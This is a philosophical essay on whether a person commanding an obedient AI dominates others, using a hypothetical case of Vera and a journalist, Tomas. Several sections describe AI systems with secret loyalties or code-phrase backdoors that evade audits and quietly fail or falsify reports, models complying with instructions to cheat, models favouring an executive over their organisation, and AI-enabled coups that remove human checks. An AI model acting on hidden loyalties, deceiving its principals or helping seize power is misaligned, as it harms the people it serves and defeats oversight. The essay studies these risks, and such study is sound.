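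METR publishes the best-known measurements of how reliably AI systems complete long tasks. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fit a curve for each AI system that predicts the chance of success from that length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the system can manage, not how long the system can run unattended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. It found that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be about a tenfold increase in a year.

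Vera may not be able to make up for a 50% success rate by trying again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports on GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore get it through about two-thirds of such tasks at most. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. Vera couldn't tell from the 50% figure whether her system would always succeed or always fail at breaking into Tomas's bank. She would have to try it to find out, and a failed break-in might bring the police.

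For its holder to count on it, a power must work more than half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because measuring that would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Kinniment and colleagues' 27-hour figure is therefore no guide to what a model will do almost every time someone orders it to.

The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62. A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026)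 reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Performance on ordinary work is weaker than the horizons might suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations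 useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

None of these figures measures power over people. The tasks behind METR's horizons come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results a computer can check. Breaking into Tomas's phone is the part of Vera's power most like these tasks, since it is a cybersecurity task and the system could check whether it had succeeded. Closing his accounts might mean deceiving a bank clerk, or getting past a fraud team that noticed the attempt halfway through. METR warns that most jobs involve dealing with other people, and that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Following Tomas around the city takes drones as well as software, and finding the secret that would frighten him most takes judgment.

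So a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that anyone who commands a current model could do to Tomas what Vera can. They might still be able to interfere with him in lesser ways, because some of these are short and simple. A person could forge a dozen complaints to Tomas's editor in an hour, and a system that did this reliably would give its principal some power over his work even if it could never get into his bank.

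AI systems are also improving quickly, so the answer for a particular system may soon change. A system that couldn't break into Tomas's phone in spring might be able to by autumn, after a routine update from its maker. Vera would then have acquired the material power without asking for it or hearing about it, and she could find out by asking the system one question.

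## Commanding people and commanding an obedient AI

Vera's AI system carries out her orders, whereas soldiers may refuse a general's. Nearly everyone who has had great power has relied on other people for it, but many of those subordinates were loyal, so it isn't obvious that an obedient AI gives Vera anything a loyal staff wouldn't.

### The Can Do test

Niko Kolodny has described a test of whether one agent has power over another, the Can Do test. He doesn't endorse it, but he thinks republicans are committed to something like it. As Simpson sets it out, it has three steps:

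1. Imagine that B wills to interfere with A, however unlikely that is.
2. Keep everything else as it is, as far as possible, including what everyone else wills.
3. Ask whether B then interferes with A. If so, B has power over A, and otherwise not.

Step 1 sets aside B's good character, as republicans want. Step 2 keeps the test from finding power everywhere. Suppose Tomas's neighbour could lock Tomas in a cellar only if the police looked away, and they wouldn't. If we could also imagine the police changing their minds, the neighbour would count as having power over Tomas, and by this test no law could protect anyone.

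### Three masters and a slave

Simpson applies the test to a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two can together. Lovett and Pettit add a simple version in which two of the masters already coordinate. If either of them wills to interfere, the other is there to help, so they have power under the test, and nobody disputes that these two dominate the slave.

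In Simpson's "nearly coordinated" case, the first master is ready to interfere as soon as someone joins him, but the other two are kind and refuse. If the second master willed to interfere and the others' wills stayed the same, the first would join in and the slave would suffer. The second master therefore has power over the slave, and so does the third, by the same reasoning. Oddly, the first master is the only one who wishes the slave harm and the only one without power over him, because he gets no help if the other two masters' wills stay the same.

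In the last case, all three masters are kind. If any one of them turned against the slave, the other two would still refuse, so by the test nobody has power over the slave.

Simpson thinks this last result is wrong by republican standards. The slave would still be wise to keep his masters happy, though he would now be in danger only if two of them turned against him, instead of one. Simpson also gives the two cases a real setting. A Dalit, from the group once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people in parts of rural India lynched Dalits for this. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not two. In one version, an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. In the other, every villager has come to reject caste, and he pumps water without thinking of danger. The two versions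 differ only in the villagers' convictions, so if the kind master dominates his slave, the villagers who reject caste seem to dominate the Dalit together.

Republicans could reply that only individuals and organised bodies have powers, but this would conflict with their reliance on the people to keep the state in check, by revolution if necessary, since no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares the people to holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer. Under the Can Do test, nobody can rescue the swimmer before the chain exists, although together they plainly can. He therefore adds a Can Do Together test, under which a group can interfere if its members would succeed when they all willed to interfere by coordinating and the will of everyone outside the group stayed fixed.

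Almost any crowd has power over almost any individual by this test, even a king or a general. Hobbes observed that the weakest can kill the strongest by "confederacy with others". Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible. If people who haven't yet combined can have powers together, citizens can control the state, but each of them is also at the mercy of the others. If they can't, nothing controls the state, and it dominates everyone. Simpson thinks freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. Older republicans accepted this, but Pettit rules it out by requiring external control.

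### Capable teams

Lovett and Pettit agree that domination would be inescapable if every group that might combine already had the powers it would have once combined, but they deny that such groups already have those powers. Their example is a woman who runs through a park each evening, past the homes of many people. Any two of them could overpower her together. Suppose that two of these neighbours each want to attack her and would do so if they had a partner. To act as a team, each must know that the other wants this, and know that the other knows. They also need a plan that both are aware of, such as where and when to meet. In a healthy society, neither can safely ask around for an accomplice.

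A group can have the power to interfere before it wants to. Lovett and Pettit call people a capable team if, as soon as they shared a wish to interfere, they would know that they shared it and know how to act on it. They imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white, and each knows that if anyone orders the newcomer out, the rest will help enforce the order. The white customers dominate the newcomer even if nobody says anything.

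Whether Simpson's masters dominate the slave therefore depends on facts he leaves out. On this view, the people can also control the state without dominating each citizen. In a working democracy, citizens know that others will back them if the government abuses its power, and civic groups know how to organise protests. The same people would oppose anyone who tried to raise a mob against a random individual. Pettit makes a similar point about plans. Drivers can avoid collisions together because the rules of the road give each of them a part to play, but no rule gives them parts in an attack on cyclists.

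The reply works well for the runner and her neighbours but less well for the slave, because two masters who know each other could agree on a plan in a minute. Lovett and Pettit accept that he may have good reason to fear the masters, but they attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire the power, and deny that the masters have it yet. That denial is hard to accept when acquiring a power takes less time than using it. The reply also works better for random individuals than for members of a hated minority, as the café example shows.

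Organised groups meet these conditions most fully, so a powerful person with a chain of command does not need to find accomplices. Soldiers know who gives the orders and what to do when an order comes, and they expect the others to do it too. Lovett and Pettit observe that companies use the prospect of promotion or dismissal to keep employees obedient.

### Soldiers who refuse and soldiers who obey

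Suppose a ruler has no court above him and has never ordered anyone to arrest Tomas, and his soldiers would refuse if he did. If he decided to order the arrest and the soldiers were no more willing to obey, Tomas would still go home. The ruler can't arrest Tomas without the soldiers, just as a doorkeeper can't close a door that takes two people if his colleague won't help.

A second ruler has soldiers who would obey him. He seems to have the power that the first ruler lacks, but the test gives this result only on one reading of step 2. If we hold fixed what the soldiers have decided, none of them has decided to arrest Tomas, because nobody has told them to. We would then have to assume that they would not arrest him even if the ruler ordered it, so this ruler would have no power either. If we instead hold fixed how the soldiers are disposed to respond to orders, they would arrest Tomas when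 ordered, so the ruler does have the power.

| Who gives the order | Holding fixed what subordinates have decided | Holding fixed how they respond to orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler whose soldiers would refuse | No power | No power |
| Ruler whose soldiers would obey | No power | Power |
| Vera, with an obedient AI | Power | Power |

Vera has the power on both readings, provided the system counts as her instrument and not as an agent that makes its own decisions. In that case, nobody else's will stands between hers and Tomas's bank account, so there is no other will to hold fixed.

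The middle row shows why republicans need the second reading. On the first, a dictator would have power only over people he could overpower with his own hands. The first reading also fails in the cases where Kolodny's test seemed to work. The police have made no decision about an attack on Tomas that hasn't happened, but they protect him because they would respond to one. If their disposition to respond counts in his favour, the soldiers' disposition to obey has to count against him. Simpson also relies on the second reading, since his first master hasn't attacked anyone yet and is only ready to join in.

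It follows that loyal human staff can give their employer the same kind of power Vera has. If she had no AI but employed twenty investigators who would break into any phone she named, she would dominate Tomas through them. So we shouldn't interpret premise 2 as the claim that obedient AI makes a new kind of domination possible. If AI makes a difference, it must be to how much obedience a commander can count on, and for how long.

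Most soldiers and employees also fall somewhere between the two rulers' men. They would carry out some orders and refuse others, and much depends on the reason they are given. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies the risk of coups, says that leaders who want to dismantle a democracy from within need many helpers, so they can't openly grab power and have to offer justifications that supporters can rally behind. Such a ruler might be able to have Tomas arrested as a foreign spy but not for writing an embarrassing article, whereas Vera doesn't have to give her system a reason.

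A soldier's conscience, unlike Vera's own, is external to the person giving the orders, so it can restrain that person whatever they come to want. But it is a weak control if the ruler can dismiss soldiers who refuse and promote those who don't. Tomas would also rely on the soldiers' goodwill, much as the slave relied on the second and third masters when the first was ready to attack. He would be safer than he is with Vera but, on Pettit's view, still not entirely free.

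### Could the subordinates simply stop?

In the sixteenth century Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot's subjects could bring him down just by ceasing to support him. Since they keep the regime going by paying taxes, obeying laws and recognising the despot's authority, La Boétie thought, they must also be able to stop. If he is right, the second ruler's power looks less impressive, because the people who obey him can withdraw it.

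Pettit regards the argument as a fallacy. Each subject keeps paying taxes, expecting the others to do the same. To stop together, they would need a plan that gave each of them a part, and each would need reason to expect the others to play theirs. People may therefore be able to do something together without being able to stop together. Kolodny argues that the people could persecute anyone they liked simply by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit gives the same answer, that a plan for restraining the state doesn't include a plan for stopping.

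Davidson describes how the same problem affects soldiers, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers may hate a government and still defend it, because each expects the others to defend it and would get into trouble for holding back. A general planning a coup therefore tries to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded. One method is to gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each officer takes the others' silence for support. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could take power this way from a leader most of the rest preferred.

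So a ruler can have obedient soldiers who would all rather be rid of him. La Boétie's argument doesn't make the ruler's power over Tomas any less real today, but it does show a way he could lose it. In Pettit's terms, it isn't yet possible for the soldiers to stop obeying together, but it is possible that they will become able to. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power amid widespread discontent, which he attributes partly to soldiers belonging to the society they govern.

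If the ruler replaced perfectly loyal soldiers with perfectly obedient machines, he would have the same power over Tomas the next morning. Pettit would have to say that Tomas was no less free than before, since removing the possibility of a mutiny doesn't itself give the ruler a new power to interfere. But Tomas would have lost one of his better hopes of becoming free.

### When a commander no longer needs people

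Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of such a replacement. They argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and a working population. This need spreads power through society, and these people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on their leaders. An AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the humans who had helped him. The report also warns that an AI system might be secretly loyal to someone other than its apparent commander.

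The authors don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because armies and governments will be pressured to make them follow the law. But leaders will have reasons to want obedience, and may get it in a crisis. Davidson points out that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, whereas current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the president.

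Forethought's argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought described this as far beyond the systems of April 2025, when it published the argument. AI has since advanced quickly at software tasks, including hacking, but those advances don't provide robots that can replace soldiers. Vera needs much less than a would-be dictator. To ruin one journalist, she needs only a system that can do the work of a few skilled people without asking why.

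Suppose she had to use people instead. Closing Tomas's accounts, breaking into his phone and having drones follow him might take ten of them, including a bank official, some hackers and several drone operators. If each complies with probability 0.9, and each decides independently of the others, the chance that all ten comply is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

So even a staff this willing would carry out the full order only about 35% of the time. If the order required a hundred people, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. An unreliable staff, like an unreliable system, reduces Vera's power itself. An obedient AI of equal skill would remove this source of failure.

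The calculation often overstates how good a safeguard human staff are. If Vera needed only seven of the ten, no matter which, her chance of success would rise to about 99%. If she could replace each refuser once, with someone equally likely to comply, she would fill all ten posts about 90% of the time. People also don't decide independently. If the ten watched one another so closely that they always acted alike, they would all comply 90% of the time. Singh's account of coups suggests that soldiers often watch one another this way.

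However, a person who refuses and is replaced still knows about the order. In the original example, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten refuses, and that person could warn Tomas or go to a newspaper. Forethought lists the lack of potential whistleblowers among the advantages of AI to someone plotting a coup, who could develop weapons without human workers.

### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

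Experiments have compared how people and AI models respond when someone tells them to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 390 people to each write two instructions for reporting ten die rolls on their behalf, one for a human agent and one for a machine. The writers earned one cent for every point reported, so they gained if their agent reported all sixes. Another 975 people then acted as agents. They could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The researchers gave the same instructions to the AI model GPT-4, and later tested three more models.

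People and machines both nearly always followed honest instructions, but people were less likely to comply when told to cheat as much as possible. The researchers found the same difference in a second experiment, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross, and cheating fully meant declaring nothing. Across the two experiments, human agents complied with between about 25% and 40% of fully dishonest instructions. The machines complied with about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The difference in the die-roll task remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people and machines, so the wording can't explain it.

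These models were from 2023 and 2024, and developers train many commercial systems to refuse some requests. The most effective warning the researchers tried was a flat prohibition on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instruction, but someone who wants a machine to cheat is unlikely to add one.

The human figures are weaker evidence about Vera's imagined staff. The agents were strangers working online for a few cents, with no employer to please and no colleagues to follow. Someone who depends on a salary and sees everyone else complying may obey far more often, and soldiers train to obey, so the experiments don't show that human organisations usually refuse bad orders. But an obedient AI by definition has no reluctance to cheat for someone else, whereas the experiments show that many people will give up a little money to avoid it, even when nobody would blame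 them for doing as they were told.

Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving the instructions. In another version of the die-roll task, with 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Some of the others delegated the job to a machine by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. The dial let them get the machine to cheat without telling it how. Vera could likewise tell her system to keep a story out of the papers without thinking about what that would involve. This makes her more likely to give a bad order, though it doesn't increase her power.

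### The people who keep the machines running

Vera's system depends on people too. Technicians replace failed parts in its data centre, engineers keep the electricity flowing and guards watch the doors. If they all walked out, the system would eventually stop, so one might think Vera needs human cooperation as much as any dictator does.

But Vera doesn't need these people to cooperate with any particular order. A soldier ordered to follow Tomas knows what the ruler wants. A technician replacing a cooling fan does the same job whether the computers are planning deliveries or reading Tomas's messages, and may have no way to tell which. The system could close Tomas's accounts before anyone found out. If we run the Can Do test and hold fixed the staff's disposition to turn up and do their jobs, Vera's order succeeds. As a group, the staff are like La Boétie's taxpayers, who keep a regime going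 but have no plan for stopping it.

They would be a greater obstacle to a long campaign. Drones that followed Tomas for months would need repairs, and someone might notice where they had been. A single technician, unlike a single taxpayer, may also be able to switch the whole system off. If a technician would learn of an order against Tomas and switch it off in time, the Can Do test would give a different result, because Tomas would keep his accounts whatever Vera willed. But if the technician would notice the order and carry on working, as plenty of employees would, Vera's power would be unchanged.

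## Who dominates and who is dominated

If nobody around Vera would stop her order, Tomas is at somebody's mercy. According to Premise 3, he is at Vera's. But he could instead be at the mercy of the system, which would get into his bank, or of the company that built it, which may be able to change what the system does.

### A friendly superintelligence and a perfectly good God

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain, would dominate people even if it were friendly. It could still interfere with them whenever it liked, which is domination by Pettit's 1997 definition. Sparrow is responding to the many people who worry about superintelligence and have concluded that the task is to make it friendly. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if people are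 lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets", a position in which even a kind owner could interfere at will.

Sparrow argues that a superintelligence that interfered with people only when that was in their interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He doesn't think it would be enough for the system to ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, because a government's power is compatible with liberty only if citizens can check it when it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt. Even if the machine never wanted to turn on humanity, as some researchers hope, Sparrow writes that it would remain true that "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could". People would be free only if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to, and he is unsure whether something with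 hardwired limits on its desires would still be an agent.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies Sparrow's argument to God instead of an AI. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne concludes from these attributes that God always does what is best. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to this God. God's goodness doesn't help, since the dictator was benevolent too, and people could neither overthrow God nor look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone whom Sparrow convinces should also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck also doubts that fixed desires rule out agency. A decent person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun, and a perfectly good God would be unable to want anything immoral, yet both are agents.

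Luck argues that people shouldn't want to be completely free, without denying that God, or a friendly superintelligence, would dominate them. In Luck's example, humanity grows decadent with the help of AI and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. A superintelligence that could act against people's interests would stop them, while one that couldn't would have to let them go ahead. Luck thinks it would be better to have the first, and points out that parents need a similar power over their children. On this view, people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still step in when it is right to do so.

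A convinced republican could accept the conclusion about God, since republicans object to having a master, however good. Luck's defence also covers only a dominator who would interfere for the right reasons and no others. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would qualify, and Vera has a much weaker claim, because she may misjudge an article about her own company like anyone else. Even if she did qualify, she would still be the one dominating Tomas, though her domination would be easier to accept.

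### Whether an obedient system could want to

It is informative to say that Vera could interfere with Tomas if she wanted to, because she has wants, they may change, and nothing else protects him. The same statement about a burglar's crowbar would be nonsense, since a crowbar has no wants. Vera's AI system is harder to classify because it has no aims of its own but can work out how to achieve hers.

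On Pettit's account of agency, the AI system is more like Vera than like the crowbar. In his 2026 paper, a system is an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal as its surroundings vary, guided by its representations of them. Some agents are plan-makers, which work out what to do in whatever circumstances arise. Others are plan-takers, which have a stock of ready plans and recognise which one fits. A town council that reduces public dangers in whatever way seems best is a plan-maker, and its lifeguards, who have a drill for each kind of emergency, are plan-takers. If Vera told her system to close Tomas's accounts and the bank had just changed its security, the system would look for another way in. By Pettit's standard, it is therefore a plan-making agent.

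Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they work within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. If they are right, these systems can't dominate anyone.

Premise 3 doesn't need the stricter standard. A dominator can interfere at will, and Vera's system can't. It can choose how to get into the bank but not whether to, so Tomas's accounts don't depend on its wishes.

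The Can Do test does not show that the system itself dominates Tomas, even though it would surely close his accounts if it willed to. Vera would still be the same woman if she turned on Tomas, but an AI with a grudge against him would no longer be an obedient AI. A fault in the system's training might one day produce such an agent, but none has power over Tomas yet.

The friendly superintelligence is different because it already decides for itself how to treat people, and happens to treat them kindly. If Vera's system turned out to have aims of its own, even harmless ones, Tomas would have to worry about its will as well as hers. Human helpers always pose this problem. A loyal soldier might use his gun against Tomas for private reasons, so unless something restrains the soldier, Tomas is vulnerable to him as well as to the ruler.

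Replacing people with algorithms can therefore remove some dominators. Sparks and Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination by removing officials' discretion in applying the law. Nobody's case would then depend on whether an official was hungry or in a bad mood. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge of the algorithm, so that citizens can challenge its decisions. Nobody in Tomas's city has any influence over Vera, and her system removes the discretion of the bank clerk, the hacker and the drone operator but not her own.

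Vera might also give a vague order, such as to keep Tomas quiet, and let the system choose the method. A slaveholder who left the choice of punishments to an overseer gave his slaves a second master, whom they had reason to please. But Tomas could gain nothing by trying to please the system, because it would pick whatever method best served Vera's order.

### Developers who can withdraw or retrain the system

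Suppose Vera obtained the system from a developer instead of building it. A company has purposes and can change its mind, so it can dominate people in a way the obedient system can't. Both Vera and the developer may have power over Tomas by the Can Do test, just as two people with keys to his flat can each get in without the other.

If the developer can only withdraw the system, it has no power over Tomas, because switching the system off would not close his accounts or do anything else to him. But it might ruin Vera, whose business depends on the system, so the developer could have power over her while she has power over Tomas. The ability to withdraw the system matters to Tomas only as a possible check on Vera. If the developer would never use it on his behalf, Vera remains his only dominator.

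A developer that can retrain the system is in a stronger position. If it can send out an update tonight that makes the system obey it, it could have Tomas's accounts closed by morning, whatever Vera wanted. Vera and the developer then both dominate Tomas, and a promise from one would not protect him from the other. The developer has only the potential to dominate him if retraining would take a year and need Vera's consent, or if she would notice the update and shut the system down before it could act.

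In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) groups developers with deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, and argues that in fields such as healthcare they dominate users of AI systems and society more widely. Maas's reasons are that they make the important decisions, the systems are too opaque for anyone to hold developers and deployers properly to account, and social structures make it hard for the people affected to object. Grouping them makes sense when the worry is how a hospital's system treats all its patients, since the developer settles much of that in the design. It is less helpful when the worry is an order against one person, which Vera can give but a developer that can only switch the system off cannot.

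### Loyalties the commander doesn't know about

The developer might also keep a way of commanding the system that Vera never hears about. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Someone other than the developer could also create one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who tampers with the training data and hides the loyalty even from the developer.

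People can already build secret loyalties into AI systems on a small scale. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, in ways that escape audits that examine only a model's behaviour. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Forethought's 2025 report on coups describes how such a loyalty might spread. A chief executive with an AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation would pass the loyalty on to the systems it designed.

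Suppose Oskar, an executive at the developer, can override Vera's instructions with a code phrase, and the system obeys her the rest of the time. Oskar then dominates Tomas. Vera does too, as long as Oskar doesn't care what happens to Tomas, because the system would still carry out her orders. But if Tomas is Oskar's brother, and Oskar has arranged for the system to fail quietly at any order against him, Vera has no power over Tomas, even if she believes she does, and Oskar is his only dominator. Oskar's affection doesn't change this because, like Vera's restraint, it isn't an external control. Both Oskar and Vera still dominate everyone else within the system's reach. Oskar also dominates Vera, because he could have the system feed her false reports, and misrepresenting someone's options is a form of interference.

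Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely they are active and by how much the model chooses its own actions. They range from a fixed phrase that triggers a single fixed act to a model that continually judges for itself when and how to help its hidden principal. Domination also depends on whether the principal can still use the loyalty or call it off. If somebody planted it years ago and can no longer do either, it still threatens Tomas, but his safety doesn't depend on anyone's present goodwill. A loyalty also gives no power to a beneficiary who is unaware of it. The person whose views the frontier model consulted could have used this to influence what its users read, but only after finding out about it.

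A loyalty that a developer has openly written down is no less dangerous to Tomas than a hidden one if nobody does anything about it, but publicity gives other people a chance to act. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, whereas hidden ones require technical detection.

### Boards and customers

Vera's company might decide that the system should obey only a majority of its five directors, of whom she is one. She can then no longer have Tomas's accounts closed if the other four would vote against her, but the board still can. Lovett and Pettit count a collection of people as a group agent if they have organised themselves to form common judgments, keep to common purposes and coordinate their efforts, and a board with a voting procedure does this. So the board has replaced Vera as Tomas's dominator. Pettit similarly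 says that the town council would dominate the residents of one quarter if it had the power to discriminate against them.

The voting rule can matter a great deal. If any one director could give the system orders, Tomas would have five dominators instead of one. Under majority rule, an individual director may still have power over him at particular times. When exactly two of the other four are ready to vote against Tomas, Vera's vote decides the matter, and she is like the kind master whose colleague needs only her agreement to act.

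Joint command may also be only a formality. If the other directors always vote as Vera wishes, she commands the system through them, as a ruler does through obedient soldiers. The system itself might also favour her. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories as assistants reporting to a human supervisor in an organisation. The models acted in the chief executive's personal interests, even at the expense of the organisation they were supposed to serve. If the board owned such a system but Vera gave it its daily instructions, it might treat her interests as the company's. This alone wouldn't give her power over Tomas, because a system may favour its supervisor and still refuse an order that the board has forbidden. But company rules may be a poor guide to who commands the system.

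Vera could also be an ordinary customer, using the system within limits that its provider sets and she can't remove. Suppose the system will write letters for her but won't break into a phone. She has no power over Tomas's phone, though she might still be able to flood his editor with complaints. If the provider can run the system without the limits, it has more power than she does over Tomas and everyone else the system can reach.

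In a variant of this case, only the provider can lift the limits, and only Vera has the drones and the access to the bank's network needed to attack Tomas, so neither can attack him alone. Their contract, phone line and procedure for changing the limits may be enough to make them a capable team. If so, they would dominate Tomas together, although neither would separately. But if the provider's staff would report any customer who asked them to lift the limits for an attack, Vera would be more like someone living by the park who can't safely ask the neighbours to help attack a runner.

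### Whether the power needs a social structure behind it

Dorothea Gädeke thinks that the ability to have an order carried out is not enough for domination. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, she imagines a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park. Pettit counts the mugger as a dominator, but Gädeke asks whom he dominates. If the capacity to interfere is enough, he seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a man nearby who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is aiming at, domination seems to be the same as interference.

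Gädeke's solution is to restrict domination to power that rests on social norms and practices. In an equal society, a man may be able to attack a woman in the park when nobody is around, but he loses that power as soon as somebody turns up. In a deeply sexist society, witnesses and a call to the police make no difference, because the courts hardly ever convict. His power is then robust because of what many other people do and accept. Gädeke calls these people, who sustain a power without holding it themselves, "peripheral agents". So where nobody tolerates mugging, a mugger dominates no one, even though he is a danger to everyone. If people tolerate the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed but none of the men, although he could shoot them too.

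On this view, whether Vera dominates Tomas depends on why nobody stops her. If she is a clever criminal whom the police haven't caught yet, she is like the mugger in the equal society. If the police never investigate people of her standing, she has the backing Gädeke requires. Missing institutions can also count as backing. Gädeke holds that domination would be everywhere in a state of nature because, without institutions, the most forceful would hold power. Under premise 4, Vera can act with lasting impunity, so in most realistic versions of her case Gädeke could agree that she dominates Tomas.

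An unrealistic version of the case causes more trouble for Gädeke's view. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it needs no human support, because she regards domination as a social practice between humans. She argues that no human could have such robust power unless others at least tacitly enabled it by not constraining it. An obedient AI might make this false. If Vera's machines could repair and power themselves, and no police force could stop them, she would be a human with the alien's kind of power. Other people would not be enabling her by failing to restrain her, since they would be unable to. Gädeke would then seem committed to the implausible claim that Vera ceased to dominate Tomas once she became too strong for anyone to stop.

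Lovett and Pettit avoid this result because their definition does not specify where a power comes from. They agree that it usually comes from social structures, and they accept that structures dominate people in a derived sense, by making it possible for someone to dominate them. In their view, the mugger dominates the person he finds alone in the park, but only in that situation.

Gädeke objects that this broader definition treats a white man mugging a Black woman in a racist and sexist society just like a Black woman mugging a white man, and so hides the difference between ordinary crime and systematic oppression. The objection is stronger for muggers, whose power lasts a few minutes, than for Vera, whose power over Tomas lasts as long as her system does. Lovett and Pettit can accept much of what Gädeke says about peripheral agents. They point out that Northerners who enforced the Fugitive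 Slave Act helped maintain slavery without owning anyone, and that many people may therefore share responsibility for one person's domination of another. The officials who leave Vera alone may share responsibility in the same way.

### Who is within reach

Vera dominates a person if her power extends to that person's basic liberties and they lack adequate protection against it. They don't need to have met her or know what she can do. Tomas meets both conditions if premise 4 is true.

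Vera doesn't have to know about Tomas to dominate him. On Pettit's account, as Gädeke presents it, a gunman doesn't dominate a visitor at the far end of the park whom he hasn't seen. But the gunman has to find someone before he can do anything to them, whereas Vera could order her system to silence whoever was investigating her company, and it would find Tomas for her. Being a stranger to her therefore doesn't protect him, or anyone else the system could identify from a description.

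Vera has two powers over her employees. She can use the system to reach their phones and bank accounts, as she can with Tomas, and she can dismiss them. A labour tribunal that reliably reinstated anyone she dismissed unfairly would control her power as an employer but not her power through the system. She might even use the system to get round the tribunal, by forging a record of misconduct that the judges would believe. Some employees, such as the technicians who keep the computers running, would also help to sustain Vera's power over them. Gädeke's account allows for this, since the same person can be a victim of domination in one relation and a peripheral agent or a dominator in another.

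A blogger in another country is out of range of Vera's drones, but the system can still read her messages and empty her account. So Vera can interfere with fewer of the blogger's liberties than of Tomas's. But those liberties may be less protected, because the blogger's own police can't arrest Vera and the police in Vera's city may take no interest in a foreigner. Hamilton sees a similar gap in the regulation of social media, where companies operate platforms across borders and national institutions struggle to hold them accountable. Whether the blogger is more or less free than Tomas depends on how one weighs the number of choices Vera could interfere with against how well each choice is protected.

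A government minister in Tomas's city might be much safer than either of them. Suppose the state secures her phone, her guards can bring down a drone, and her bank would restore her accounts within the hour. None of this depends on Vera's wishes, so Vera has little power over the minister, even though the system could reach an ordinary citizen. But a gap in this protection could give Vera power over her. If the minister's son has an ordinary phone, Vera could threaten to publish his messages unless the minister voted a certain way, and a credible threat interferes with the minister's choice.

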